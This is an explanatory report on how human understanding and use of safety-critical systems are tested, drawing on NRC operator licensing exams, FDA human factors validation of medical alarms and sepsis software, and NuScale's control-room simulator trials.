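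The examination is meant to separate applicants who are ready from those who are not, rather than to confirm that everyone knows a particular vital fact. Writers therefore aim for questions that roughly 70% to 90% of applicants should answer correctly. The NRC regards a question that everyone gets right as possibly too easy, though the same result would be ideal for a device manufacturer checking a critical warning.

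The case for the examination is that it covers a lot of material quickly and in much the same way at every plant. The NRC argues that the examination is valid because its questions reflect the job, require thinking similar to what operators do at work and distinguish qualified from unqualified people. It acknowledges that this depends largely on the judgement of those who write and review the questions. Comparing operators' scores with how they later handled real faults would provide more direct evidence, but serious faults are too rare to supply many cases. The NRC also relies on the operating test, which includes simulator exercises.

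Anderson (2026), in *Operator Licensing Program Office Update*, reported that the NRC is still reviewing how well the 2021 edition works and will collect some data, including pass rates, through 2027. Anderson, who heads the NRC's operator licensing branch, warned examination writers to be careful with an older collection of questions on reactor fundamentals, because some are very easy or badly constructed and none are specific to a plant. A high pass rate could therefore result from either better-prepared applicants or easier questions.

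### Recognising alarms by ear

Clinicians need to know what an alarm refers to before they can judge whether it is likely to be right. To help with this, the international medical equipment standard IEC 60601-1-8 included a set of short melodies, each for a different kind of problem, such as trouble with breathing, circulation or drug delivery. Researchers then tested whether people could tell the melodies apart.

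In *Learnability and Discriminability of Melodic Medical Equipment Alarms*, Sanderson, Wee and Lacherez (2006) taught the melodies to 33 non-anaesthetists. After two practice sessions, fewer than 30% could identify them all without error. People with at least a year of musical training did better. Participants who used the memory aids suggested in the standard were more likely to keep confusing certain pairs of melodies. In *Are Melodic Medical Equipment Alarms Easily Learned?*, Wee and Sanderson (2008) repeated the exercise with critical care nurses, only one of whom could identify every alarm after two sessions.

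Designers later turned to auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they stand for. A heartbeat, for example, signals a problem with the circulation, and rattling pills signal a problem with a drug. *The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms* (Edworthy et al., 2017) compared the melodies with several alternatives and found that people recognised the icons best and the melodies worst. *Auditory Icon Alarms Are More Accurately and Quickly Identified than Current Standard Melodic Alarms in a Simulated Clinical Setting* (McNeer et al., 2018) also found that clinicians identified icons faster and more accurately than melodies. A 2020 amendment added the icons to the standard.

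These experiments suggest that changing the alarm corrects some failures of understanding better than teaching people more about it. However, they do not test whether people know the alarm's limits. The heartbeat alarm sounds the same whether the patient's circulation is failing or a sensor has come loose, so a clinician who recognises it at once still has to decide whether to believe it.

### Three questions about a sepsis alert

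Suppose a hospital introduces software that calculates a sepsis score from a patient's vital signs and blood tests, and alerts the nurse when the score is high. One of the tests measures lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis. If nobody has measured it in the past 24 hours, the software assumes it is normal. A patient with sepsis may then have a low score and no alert. The manufacturer explains this in the instructions, and the screen shows the time of the latest lactate result.

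The hospital could use the three questions below to test whether nurses can state this limit, recognise it and apply it. For the second question, the nurse sees three patient records. Patient A has a low score and all the test results, patient B has a low score and no lactate result, and patient C has a high score and all the results.

| Ability | Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
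| State | "How do you decide how much weight to give the score?" | Says that a missing lactate result can make the score too low | Mentions missing results but not their effect | Does not mention missing results |
| Recognise | "What does each score tell you about the patient?" | Questions B's score because of the missing result, and no other score on those grounds | Questions B's score for that reason, but also wrongly says that A or C lacks a result | Does not notice B's missing result |
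| Apply | "Patient B has a temperature of 38.2°C, is breathing 22 times a minute and feels worse than this morning. There is no alert. What do you do next?" | Examines B now, and asks for a lactate test and a prompt medical review | Asks for the test but waits for the result before doing anything else | Continues routine checks because there is no alert |

To avoid giving away the answer, none of the questions mentions lactate, and the second does not reveal that anything is wrong with the records. The hospital's sepsis specialists should agree on the scoring before the test, particularly for the third question, because hospitals differ in how quickly they expect a medical review.

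A nurse might answer the first question by saying, "I check that the lactate is there, because without it the score can come out too low," which earns two points. The nurse then earns two more by identifying patient B's missing result and correctly finding nothing missing from the other records. For the third question, the nurse says they would order the lactate test and come back when the result arrives, which earns one point. The total is five out of six, or 83%.

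This would pass under the NRC's 80% rule. But the nurse's third answer lost the point for a delay that could harm the patient, and good answers to the other questions do not make up for that. The hospital should therefore report the three scores separately and ask the nurse why they would wait, as the FDA recommends for use errors. They may believe that a doctor will not come without a lactate result, in which case more teaching about the software would not help.

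Full marks on the first question show that the nurse can recall the limit when asked about the score, but not that they would think of it while looking after several patients. The result also depends on how recently they had the training. If the hospital repeated the question after three months, it would learn whether the nurse had retained the information, though the nurse might also remember the question.

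The second question is easier than the task on the ward because the nurse has only three records to examine and knows that someone wants an opinion on them. A nurse who suspected that one record was faulty and guessed would pick B a third of the time, but would still have to explain the choice. With nine records, three of them incomplete, a nurse who knew how many to look for would have a 1 in 84 chance of guessing all three. However, a longer test would also make the nurse more alert than usual to missing results.

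A nurse may answer the third question correctly for reasons unrelated to the software. Many nurses would examine a feverish patient who was breathing quickly and felt worse, whatever the score. To find out whether the software's limit affected the decision, the hospital could give half the nurses a version in which patient B has a recent, normal lactate result but is otherwise identical. If both groups ask for an equally prompt review, the nurses may be giving good care, but the hospital has no evidence from this question that they took the missing result into account. If the nurses who see the incomplete record act sooner, the missing result probably influenced them.

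Even then, the nurses have only described what they would do. They have not had to find the time of the lactate result on a crowded screen, reach a doctor by telephone or leave another patient to examine this one. Their written answers do not show how long these tasks would take them.

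## Simulated-use trials of medical devices

In a simulated-use trial, participants have to find information, decide what it means and act on it while testers watch. Device manufacturers run the most important one, the human factors validation test, on the finished product. The FDA advises them to include every critical task and to make the conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use.

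The FDA set out this method in 2016 and revised the guidance on 3 August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision aligned the definitions with current standards and left the expectations for validation testing unchanged. The FDA also deleted its outline for a test report. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, says the outline has in effect moved to the agency's May guidance on submissions.

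### Choosing the critical tasks

The manufacturer begins with a use-related risk analysis, a table of the tasks users perform, the mistakes they might make and the harm that could follow. The table below uses a shortened version of the format that Fiala and Maiorana presented. It covers the invented sepsis alert from the previous section, which treats a missing lactate result as normal.

| Task | Possible use error | Potential harm | Critical? | Safety measure | How to test it |
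|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to an alert | Dismisses it without examining the patient | Late treatment for sepsis | Yes | Alert stays on screen until the nurse records an examination | Simulated use |
| Interpret a low score when lactate is missing | Takes the score as reassurance | Sepsis goes unnoticed | Yes | "Lactate missing" appears beside the score | Simulated use and a knowledge task |
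| Export monthly statistics | Selects the wrong month | None to the patient | No | None | No test needed |

The first two tasks are critical because the FDA counts compromised medical care as harm. To find possible errors, analysts look at problems with earlier models and similar devices, and run formative evaluations, which are small trials of unfinished versions.

A manufacturer that lists tasks by what people do with the software could easily leave out the second task, because nurses don't press a button or answer an alarm when they accept a low score. The validation test would then measure how well nurses respond to alerts but not what they do when an alert fails to appear.

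### Participants and conditions

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use the device, as professionals and laypeople do. If nurses receive the sepsis alert and physicians use the score to choose treatment, the manufacturer needs at least 30 people. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part. Participants should live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ elsewhere.

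The risk analysis determines how realistic the setting must be. The FDA's examples of conditions to reproduce include dim lighting, distractions, other work and several alarms at once. In a trial of the sepsis alert, a nurse might look after three mannequins while an infusion pump sounds and a colleague asks a question. A nurse who handles the alert perfectly in a quiet room might forget it amid these demands.

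The FDA allows testers to ask participants to think aloud in formative evaluations but not in validation tests, because thinking aloud does not reflect how people actually use a device. A nurse who has to describe the screen may notice a missing lactate result only because they are describing it.

False alarms are harder to reproduce. In the earlier example of a deterioration alarm, 85% of alarms were false, and a nurse with six patients would get a real one about every 18 hours. A session of an hour or two cannot match that rate. If testers make every alarm real, they remove the main reason nurses ignore alarms. If they fit six false alarms and a real one into an hour, nurses will probably pay more attention to the alarm than they would at work.

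In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because it has given repeated false alarms, and the device stops working. The suggested remedies are to reduce the false alarms, emphasise the warning in the manual and cover the problem in training. A test would reveal the error only if participants had experienced false alarms before the real one.

### Errors, close calls and time

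Before the test, the manufacturer defines success for each task. For the sepsis alert, success might mean examining the patient and calling a physician. Observers record use errors and close calls, in which a participant gets into difficulty or makes a potentially harmful error but recovers in time. A nurse who dismisses the alert, then notices the patient's temperature and goes back to examine them, has had a close call. Observers should also note repeated attempts and signs of confusion.

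A participant's speed is a measure of success only if speed matters clinically, as it does with a defibrillator. The FDA advises manufacturers to identify time-critical tasks in advance and time only those. This stops them from treating a slow but safe response as a failure, or presenting a fast one as evidence of safety.

Under this rule, a manufacturer can also miss a dangerous delay by failing to identify the task as time-critical. In the earlier example, a nurse needed 90 seconds to deal with an alarm, but the patient needed treatment within 60. A nurse who did every step correctly would still pass unless the protocol set a 60-second limit. With that limit, the manufacturer would have to count the same performance as a failure and find out which step took too long.

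### Finding the cause of an error

After participants finish all the scenarios, testers interview them. The FDA recommends asking first about the device as a whole, then about each critical task and every error the testers saw. Interviews can uncover difficulties that observers missed, but they cannot replace observation, because people may not notice their own errors.

In another of the FDA's hypothetical cases, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they explain that the options on the screen confused them. Two others report the same confusion although they did not make the error, so an error count alone would have missed them. The manufacturer changes the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error.

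The same action can have several causes. A nurse who fails to respond to an alarm in the next room may not have heard it, may have thought a colleague was dealing with it, or may have decided it was false. A louder alarm would help only in the first case. The FDA also gives the example of a user who turns an alarm off permanently, thinking they have paused it. The remedy there is clearer labelling of the control or an extra confirmation step, rather than training on why alarms matter.

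Some people understand a risk and ignore it anyway. In another example, several participants prick a finger for a blood glucose test without first using a disinfectant wipe. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, so they would pass a knowledge task on it, but they say "that's just not how I do it." The FDA would accept the remaining risk because a redesign would probably not change the habit and the meter's benefits outweigh it.

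Manufacturers can also attribute an error to the test itself. A participant might not check an expiry date, for example, because they assume testers would not supply an expired part. The FDA accepts such explanations but warns that a large number of them may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating. Unrealistic conditions can also hide errors, and these are harder to detect because nobody investigates a task that went well.

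### What 15 participants can show

If 10% of users would make a particular error, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. The table gives the chance for other error rates and for a test with 30 participants, assuming that the participants are a random sample of users and behave as they would at work.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it with 15 participants | Chance of seeing it with 30 participants |
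|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 99.5% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% |

If a device had ten unrelated problems of this kind, each affecting 10% of users, a test with 15 participants would reveal about eight of them on average and would have only a 10% chance of revealing all ten.

A test in which none of 15 participants makes an error still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 18% of all users would make an error, there would be about a 5% chance of that result, so the manufacturer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 18%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 participants without an error, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

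The FDA supports its minimum with a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who tested computer software on 60 people and then examined smaller samples of them. Samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%. Samples of five found 86% on average, but as little as 55%. Increasing the sample from 15 to 30 raised the average by less than two percentage points.

These percentages give every problem equal weight, but the problems a small sample misses are likely to be those that affect few people. A problem that affects 1% of users would have less than a 50% chance of appearing among all 60 participants, so it might not be among the known problems. The experiment also used only one piece of software. The FDA acknowledges that people differ widely in how likely they are to encounter a problem, and that no formula gives the correct sample size. It calls 15 participants a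 practical minimum and says some types of device may need more.

The argument for small tests is that they are meant to find design faults, not to measure how often people make errors. The FDA describes validation as primarily qualitative and does not expect manufacturers to meet a numerical error rate. One participant who turns off an alarm instead of pausing it may be enough to show that the two controls look too similar. A manufacturer that can afford 45 participants may learn more from three tests of 15, improving the design between tests, than from testing all 45 on a flawed design. Testing 300 participants would give a precise estimate of how often people make errors in the simulation, but it would not make the simulation more realistic.

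Small simulated-use tests are useful for finding problems, but a test without errors does not prove that serious errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of nurses would misunderstand a new alarm the first time they heard it. Among 5,000 nurses, 50 would make the error, yet there would be an 86% chance that no one in a test of 15 nurses would make it. To learn whether a harmful error affects one user in ten or one in a thousand, regulators need other evidence, such as larger trials or records from actual use.

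### What manufacturers submit to the FDA

A manufacturer may run a validation test without submitting the results. Under the May 2026 guidance, which took effect on 1 August, it works through four decision points to find out how much to submit. Fiala and Maiorana explain them as follows:

- **Decision Point A:** Is this a change to a device that the FDA has already authorised? A manufacturer may also answer yes for a new device if it can reuse evidence from one of its own products with a similar interface. If the answer is no, it goes straight to C.
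- **Decision Point B:** Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling? If not, the submission is in Category 1 and needs only a conclusion and a short summary.
- **Decision Point C:** Does a new device have any critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? If not, the submission is in Category 2, and the manufacturer explains why it is not submitting test results.
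- **Decision Point D:** Do the interface's history of use, its complexity and the adequacy of existing safety measures call for test results? If so, the submission is in Category 3 and includes a full report. Otherwise it is in Category 2.

The 2022 draft did not include Decision Point D, and a yes at Decision Point C led directly to Category 3, as Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*. Now, a manufacturer of a new blood lancet, a disposable blade for drawing a drop of blood, can stay in Category 2 even though using the lancet involves critical tasks, because the device is simple and similar ones have been on sale for years. But replacing the black-and-white screen of an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen leads to Category 3, because the interface is complex and has a history of use errors.

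Alarms and advisory software will often be harder to categorize. The guidance lists monitoring as a feature of a complex interface, which suggests that many patient monitors belong in Category 3. But Lenz asks whether a record of safe use with similarly complex devices could justify omitting the test results. Maiorana said that the weight of each consideration varies by device and that the FDA has not adopted a fixed definition of complexity, partly because features such as AI keep changing what counts as complex.

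The category determines what a manufacturer submits, not what testing it should do. The FDA recommends keeping human factors records even when the manufacturer does not submit them, and Lenz thinks inspectors may look at them more closely. Lenz also advises companies, based on experience with the agency's reviewers, to be ready to share results that the guidance does not require them to submit.

### A better algorithm behind the same screen

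The lesion-detection software from the previous section is in Category 1 because only its algorithm changes. Fiala and Maiorana presented a two-paragraph sample statement in which the manufacturer concludes that people can use the device without serious use errors and that the change needs no additional safety measures.

Physicians' experience with the old version could still cancel out the improvement. Suppose the old version misses 10 of every 100 lesions, most of them flat. A physician who has learned this looks closely at flat areas and finds eight of the ten. The new version misses only five, but most are small and raised. The physician keeps concentrating on flat areas and finds two of them. The software now misses half as many lesions, but the number that both the software and the physician miss has risen from two to three.

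These numbers are invented, and a physician who examines everything carefully would benefit from the improvement. But if the original validation test covered only whether physicians could operate the software and respond to its markers, repeating it would not settle the matter. The new test would need to include lesions that the new version misses and physicians who were used to the old one.

Labelling may also not often stay the same after such a change. The classification rules for this software require labelling to summarise the results of clinical and standalone performance tests, according to Innolitics's copy of an FDA record. An FDA paper on AI software explains that a change requires a new submission if it significantly affects the device's performance. A change that large might well make the published figures out of date.

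Updating the figures would take the submission past Decision Point B, but it would still fall in Category 2, with no user test, if the manufacturer concluded that the change affected no critical task. That conclusion may depend on how the manufacturer defines the task. Looking at the area the software has marked is the same task as before, but searching for lesions the software may have missed is a different task.

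The FDA's approach spares manufacturers from retesting the same screen whenever they improve an algorithm. Such retesting could delay better software. The manufacturer could cheaply address the remaining gap in users' knowledge by telling existing users which kinds of lesion the new version misses, then asking a sample of them a few weeks later what it misses.

### Published results for two alarms

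The FDA's published summaries of its reviews of new types of device usually contain little detail about human factors tests. *De Novo Classification Request for Owlet Dream Sock* is one of the more informative. It concerns a sock that measures a healthy infant's pulse and blood oxygen at home. A base station sounds an alarm if oxygen saturation falls below 80%, or if the pulse falls below 50 or rises above 220 beats a minute.

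All 20 lay caregivers in the simulated-use test responded to the alarms by checking the infant and correcting the cause. By the same calculation as before, this result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

The test also covered only part of what caregivers need to understand. The published result describes what caregivers did when the alarm sounded, not what they would do if the infant looked ill and the alarm stayed silent. The sock gives no reading when the infant moves too much, and the manufacturer does not intend the alarm to catch every episode. The FDA lists over-reliance as a risk because a caregiver might not seek treatment for an infant with obvious symptoms if the device has not sounded.

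The manufacturer assessed false alarms separately in 66 infants in intensive care. Specificity was 100% for a slow pulse and 99.86% for low oxygen, and the FDA concluded that the risk of false alarms was low. The summary does not explain what counted as a single non-event, so parents cannot work out from these figures how many false alarms to expect in a month. It also gives no sensitivity for the alarms.

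FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Masimo Corporation SafetyNet Opioid System* covers a monitor for people who take opioids, which can slow breathing dangerously. The monitor has three alarm levels. The lowest sounds at the bedside and on a phone, the middle one also sends text messages to emergency contacts, and the highest leads to a call from an emergency dispatcher, who can send an ambulance.

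The manufacturer used knowledge tasks and simulated use, and the participants included people who use illicit opioids. The FDA concluded that no unacceptable risks remained, but it did not publish the number of participants, the tasks, the questions or any errors. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether everyone succeeded or some failed for reasons the agency considered acceptable.

Someone who takes opioids alone at home needs to know that the ambulance call is the least sensitive part of the system. In data from 641 opioid users, 130 of whom had dangerously impaired breathing, the two lower alarm levels detected every case. The highest level detected only 79%, so the monitor would not have called the dispatcher in about 27 cases. The highest level also gave far fewer alarms, 1,097 compared with 8,366 for the lowest.

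The FDA reports that in 17 overdoses involving illicit opioids, the lowest alarm came 3.42 minutes after the injection and 2.40 minutes before someone intervened. For the highest alarm, the figures were 4.80 and 1.06 minutes. Each pair adds up to about 5.8 minutes, which suggests that the analysts applied the alarm rules to recordings of the same rescues. If so, the figures measure how much warning each alarm would have given, not how quickly people respond to one. The simulated-use test could have measured response times, but the FDA did not publish any.

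Short accounts like these are common. For the SNOO, a bassinet without this kind of alarm, the FDA reported that 15 people performed tasks such as swaddling a doll and securing it in the bassinet, and that the study "met the acceptance criteria". It did not report how many errors or close calls occurred. Publishing their number and causes would let hospitals and other manufacturers learn from problems the testers had already found.

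### Testing for over-reliance

The FDA often names human factors testing as a way to control over-reliance, including for the infant monitor, another oxygen monitor and software that predicts sepsis. But if the device is right in every scenario, a participant who checks it carefully and one who follows it blindly will perform equally well. To tell them apart, testers have to include scenarios in which the device is wrong or gives no result.

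The sepsis software offers several realistic ways to do this. It calculates a score from up to 22 pieces of information about a patient, as Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's review, describes. Ten of them, including lactate, may be missing. The software estimates the missing values and lists them on the results screen. Testers could use scenarios such as these:

- **A score that looks like a percentage.** The software gives a score of 20, which means "sepsis possible" but not a 20% chance of sepsis. Testers ask the participant to hand the patient over to a colleague, and note whether they describe the score as a probability.
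- **A low score with missing results.** The patient looks ill, and the screen lists lactate as unavailable. Testers observe whether the participant examines the patient further or accepts the score.
- **No score at all.** If the software still lacks a required result after three and a half hours, it displays "No Result". Testers observe whether the participant goes back to the patient or treats the missing score as good news.

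Testers would also need a comparison group, which the FDA's validation method does not require. Suppose 15 physicians see the ill patient with a misleadingly low score, and nine fail to order treatment. Another 15 see the same patient without a score, and three fail. The score appears to have tripled the failures, but if it had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Even a strong effect could therefore be hard to establish with groups of this size.

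Interviews would help to explain the nine failures. If most of those physicians missed the notice that lactate was unavailable, the manufacturer could make it more prominent and test it again. If they saw the notice and trusted the score anyway, a larger one would probably make little difference.

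## Simulator trials of nuclear control rooms

In a nuclear control room, several operators share alarms, displays, procedures and automatic controls, and a weakness in one of these can make the others harder to use. The NRC therefore expects designers to test them all together, with crews, in a simulator. This test, called integrated system validation, is more demanding than a test of a single device because the simulated plant responds to everything the crew does, including its mistakes.

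In 1997, O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, in *Integrated System Validation*, set out the reasoning behind these trials for the NRC. Designers cannot foresee every way in which the parts of a complex system will interact, so checking that each part is reliable does not show how the whole will perform. A trial supports a prediction about a real plant only if:

- the simulator, crews and events resemble the real ones
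- the measurements cover the aspects of performance that matter
- the way testers run the trial does not distort the results
- the results are strong enough to support a conclusion about other crews and other days.

### Scenarios, simulators and crews

The NRC asks designers to choose scenarios that cover a range of plant conditions, tasks and circumstances known to cause errors. The conditions run from routine start-up to severe accidents, and include failures of sensors, alarms, displays and computerised procedures. The circumstances include fatigue, heavy workload and a sudden burst of signals after a quiet period. The NRC also asks designers not to favour scenarios that are easy to stage, that follow textbook accidents or that crews will probably handle well.

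In one of the NRC's examples, a scenario tests whether a crew can cope with a missing warning. In a pressurised-water reactor, a broken tube in a steam generator lets radioactive water leak into the steam side of the plant, where radiation monitors normally detect it. If those monitors have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. Procedures help the crew treat the symptoms, but to identify the broken tube, operators must work out which combination of failures would produce these readings. Unlike in a written examination question, nobody tells them that an instrument has failed.

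The simulator should match the real control room's layout, lighting and noise, and deliver information with the same delays. It should also include controls the scenario does not need, because neighbouring controls affect how people find and use the ones they need. But even a very faithful simulator can produce only the failures its programmers included. At Salem, a keyboard error probably silenced the alarms, and a simulator whose alarm panel could only be working or dead would not have revealed that this was possible.

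Crews should resemble the plant's future operators in qualifications, experience and age. Designers should train them until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. The NRC also advises against using members of the design organisation, participants in earlier evaluations or crews chosen for unusual skill.

### Measuring performance and ranking problems

Before the trial, the designer sets pass/fail criteria, such as completing an action within the time the safety analysis allows. Other measures are diagnostic, meaning they help explain what happened but do not decide whether the design passes. Measures of situation awareness and workload are often diagnostic.

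Testers can assess situation awareness by asking operators about the state of the plant, or by planting a fault and watching whether the crew finds it. They often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure. These measures can reveal problems that a pass/fail criterion misses. For example, a crew might start the right pump in time but mistake a failed sensor for a broken pipe. The crew would pass that task, but testers would see from its answers that its next action might be wrong.

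When a crew misses a criterion, the designer records a human engineering discrepancy. NuScale Power, a US company that designs small reactors, ranked its discrepancies as follows:

| Priority | Possible effect | What NuScale undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plant safety, directly or indirectly | Resolve it before completing the validation |
| 2 | Plant performance or the operability of equipment | Resolve it before handing the design over to a plant's future owner |
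| 3 | Less serious | Resolve it or leave the future owner to assess it |

Under NuScale's plan, any failure to meet a pass/fail criterion was priority 1. The NRC expects designers to resolve such failures before it accepts a design. It also asks them to consider smaller discrepancies together, because several minor faults in one system's displays could add up to a serious one.

### The simulator part of the licence examination

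The licence examination for reactor operators can use the same kind of simulator and similar faults, but it tests the applicant rather than the control room. Under the NRC's examination standards, applicants work through scenarios in small crews, filling the positions they would hold on shift. Instruments and equipment fail during the scenario, which usually builds up to a major event.

Examiners watch the crew but grade each applicant separately, so one member can fail while the others pass. They assess how well the applicant diagnoses events, follows procedures, operates the controls and communicates. They also grade senior applicants on directing the crew and applying the plant's operating limits. An error on a task that is vital to safety lowers an applicant's grade more than a minor slip does.

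If an applicant overlooks an alarm in the licensing examination, the NRC may refuse a licence, whereas the same mistake by a trained crew in a design validation means the designer has to ask whether the alarm was too easy to miss. A skilled applicant may pass the examination by working around a poor display, and a successful validation does not show that every future operator will be competent.

NuScale Power's *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) compares designers who run a validation to a plant's training department running a licence examination. Both have an interest in a good result, but the training department can retrain an applicant who fails, whereas designers may have to change their own work if their crews fail.

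### The 2016 staffing trials

NuScale's first design had up to 12 reactors in one plant, with six licensed operators running all of them from a single control room. The NRC had previously allowed at most two reactors per control room, according to NEI Magazine. NuScale had to show that six operators were enough.

In August 2016, two crews each ran three scenarios over two weeks. NuScale chose events that would create the most work and the greatest risk, including faults on several reactors at once. NRC staff watched the trials for one of the two weeks.

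The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its safety evaluation of the 12-reactor design, reports that the operators completed every task and appeared to have a manageable workload. When power rose unexpectedly in one reactor, they noticed within seconds and used other readings to confirm what was happening. NuScale's measurements of situation awareness and workload were also acceptable.

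These results supported the staffing plan, but they came from only a few scenarios, and the participants' relatively short training had focused on what those scenarios required. NuScale ran a much broader trial two years later.

### The 2018 validation

NuScale hired 22 people for the validation. Nine had held licences at commercial nuclear plants, eight had worked at commercial plants without a licence or had operated naval reactors, and five were engineering graduates with no operating experience. The NRC considered this mix representative of the plant's future operators. One participant had also taken part in the 2016 trials, and another already worked for NuScale but had not worked on the control-room design.

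The participants spent nine weeks in the classroom and then ten weeks in the simulator. There were 56 lectures, followed by 36 simulator sessions for each of three six-person crews (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2019). NuScale gave the participants periodic written examinations and a final examination in the simulator. Only those who reached an acceptable standard could join a crew.

The validation itself had 12 scenarios. It lasted seven weeks according to the NRC, whose staff observed for two of those weeks, and 11 according to Nuclear Plant Journal. Three crews took part, but NuScale's plan required only two to run each scenario. The crews therefore completed at least 24 runs, but the evidence on any one scenario may come from just two crews. The plan arranged the scenarios so that all three crews would perform, at least once, each of six control-room actions that could help in a very unlikely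 severe accident.

No NuScale plant existed to compare the simulator with, so the company checked it against engineering analyses and expert judgement. Two columns in the simulator room sometimes blocked operators' view of the displays. The real control room would not have these columns, but the NRC accepted the difference because it made the operators' work harder.

NuScale also departed from the NRC's advice that nobody from the design team should help run the validation. It argued that people who knew what a feature was meant to do would notice when it fell short. To limit bias, it included two independent observers and kept their comments for later review. It also pointed out that objective criteria, not the observers' opinions, would determine which discrepancies were priority 1.

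The crews met every pass/fail criterion except one. They made several errors, but no crew operated the wrong equipment or endangered the simulated plant. Their workload was generally low and their situation awareness high. In the few cases where a score crossed NuScale's threshold for concern, the company interviewed the operators to find out why.

### Failed automation and degraded displays

NuScale's control room relies more on automation than existing US plants do, so its validation particularly emphasized failures of automation, instruments and displays. Chowdhury (2019), in *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC*, reports that NuScale tested these failures several times and found no priority 1 or 2 discrepancies related to them.

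In one scenario, the crew had to evacuate the control room. Before leaving, the operators shut down the reactors and started their safety systems. One operator took three seconds to do this for one reactor, but another reactor failed to shut down. The crew shut it down from a remote station, which NuScale simulated by switching off the screens that would not be available there. They then sent a colleague to trip the safety equipment at its cabinets.

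Operators also suggested that the display show every step of an automatic sequence, not just the current one. Seeing the whole sequence makes it easier to notice that the automation has skipped a step or is about to do something unsuitable. NuScale classed the discrepancies containing these suggestions as priority 3.

These tests probably reveal more about failures that trigger a notification than about those that don't. NuScale designed the control room to sound an alarm when an automatic sequence fails, and a separate monitor warns operators if the main control systems stop working. Operators praised the notifications, but Chowdhury does not give separate results for failures without one, or say how long crews took to notice any of the failures.

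To test for a repeat of Salem, NuScale could have silenced an alarm without telling the crew, introduced a fault that should have set it off, and measured how long they took to find the fault from other displays. A crew that responds well to the message "automation failed" has shown that it can manage without the automation, but not that it would notice the failure without the message.

### A missed emergency declaration

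In one scenario, both crews tested failed a criterion concerning an emergency action level, a preset condition that requires a plant to declare an emergency of a particular class. Operators have 15 minutes to make the declaration, which starts the plant's emergency plan.

Under NuScale's plan, the failure was priority 1, but the company lowered it to priority 2. It argued that artefacts of the test had contributed to the failure, and that plant safety was unaffected because the operators and the plant's design had dealt with the underlying event. It also considered the 15-minute limit conservative because accidents would develop slowly at this plant. NRC staff initially disagreed with the classification because they worried that in a more serious event, operators might not be able to carry out the emergency plan as required.

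The staff then looked for a fault in the design. They compared the chart that operators use to classify emergencies with the plant's safety display, and found that the display provided the necessary information. The technical specifications, which set the plant's operating limits, could resolve any ambiguity. The chart was only a sample, because each plant's owner would eventually write its own. The staff ruled out the display and the chart as significant causes and accepted more training as the remedy, although the FDA generally prefers a design change.

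This comparison shows that the information was available, but not that a busy crew could find and interpret it within 15 minutes. Both crews failed, so one person's lapse is a less likely explanation. Crews did make the required declarations in other scenarios, though. Chowdhury attributes the difficulty to a specific set of low-probability conditions, but does not describe them or name the test artefacts. If the crews had never practised a declaration in such conditions, training could well solve the problem. If they were too busy to consult the chart, a prompt on the display or another person to watch for the declaration might help more.

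Chowdhury says the disagreement about priority mattered little because NuScale had promised to correct both kinds of discrepancy, but the deadlines differed. If the discrepancy had been priority 1, NuScale would have had to resolve it before completing the validation. The change also undermined one of NuScale's safeguards against bias, because the company had said that objective criteria would determine which discrepancies were priority 1. The NRC later cited the absence of priority 1 discrepancies in several findings, including that safe operation required no design changes.

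NuScale did not test whether the extra training worked. The staff accepted this because the plant's eventual owner would be responsible for training, and because experience at existing reactors suggested that training was a reasonable way to correct missed declarations. They also reasoned that a retest would reveal little, since crews that had just had remedial training would know to look out for declarations.

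The last reason is a good argument against giving the same two crews the same scenario again, but a weaker one against testing a new crew. NuScale could have added the extra instruction to a new crew's normal training programme, then included a declaration in an unfamiliar scenario with plenty of other work. The operators would have had no particular reason to expect it. The main objection is cost, since NuScale's programme took 19 weeks. A future owner that has to train its crews anyway could run this test for much less money, and NuScale passed on recommendations for the owner's training programme.

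NuScale retested design changes. In one case it used two operators instead of five and stopped the scenario once they had used the altered display. Leaving out the other three was reasonable because they would not have used that display. But a shortened scenario can show only whether people can use the new display when they need it, not whether they would remember to look at it during a long, busy shift.

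### Why a ratio can hide a small margin

NuScale compared the time operators took for certain actions with the time available. For tasks that directly help prevent core damage or a large release of radiation, operators had to finish within 75% of the available time, which left a margin for slower crews and for days when a crew performs worse than usual.

NRC staff objected that a ratio can make a short task look safer than it is. The invented figures below show the problem.

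| Time available | Time taken | Ratio | Time left | Within 75%? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 seconds | 14 seconds | 0.70 | 6 seconds | Yes |
| 60 minutes | 48 minutes | 0.80 | 12 minutes | No |

If an operator opens the wrong display first and loses ten seconds, the shorter task takes 24 seconds and misses its deadline. The same mistake hardly matters in the longer task, even though that task fails the 75% test. Many delays, such as repeating an instruction or checking a second instrument, last about as long whether the deadline is seconds or an hour away.

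NuScale replied that very few of the actions had short time limits. It said that those that did, such as emergency declarations, were not necessary for the plant's safety and had conservative limits set to satisfy regulations. The staff accepted this explanation, although the emergency declaration was the only criterion that the crews missed.

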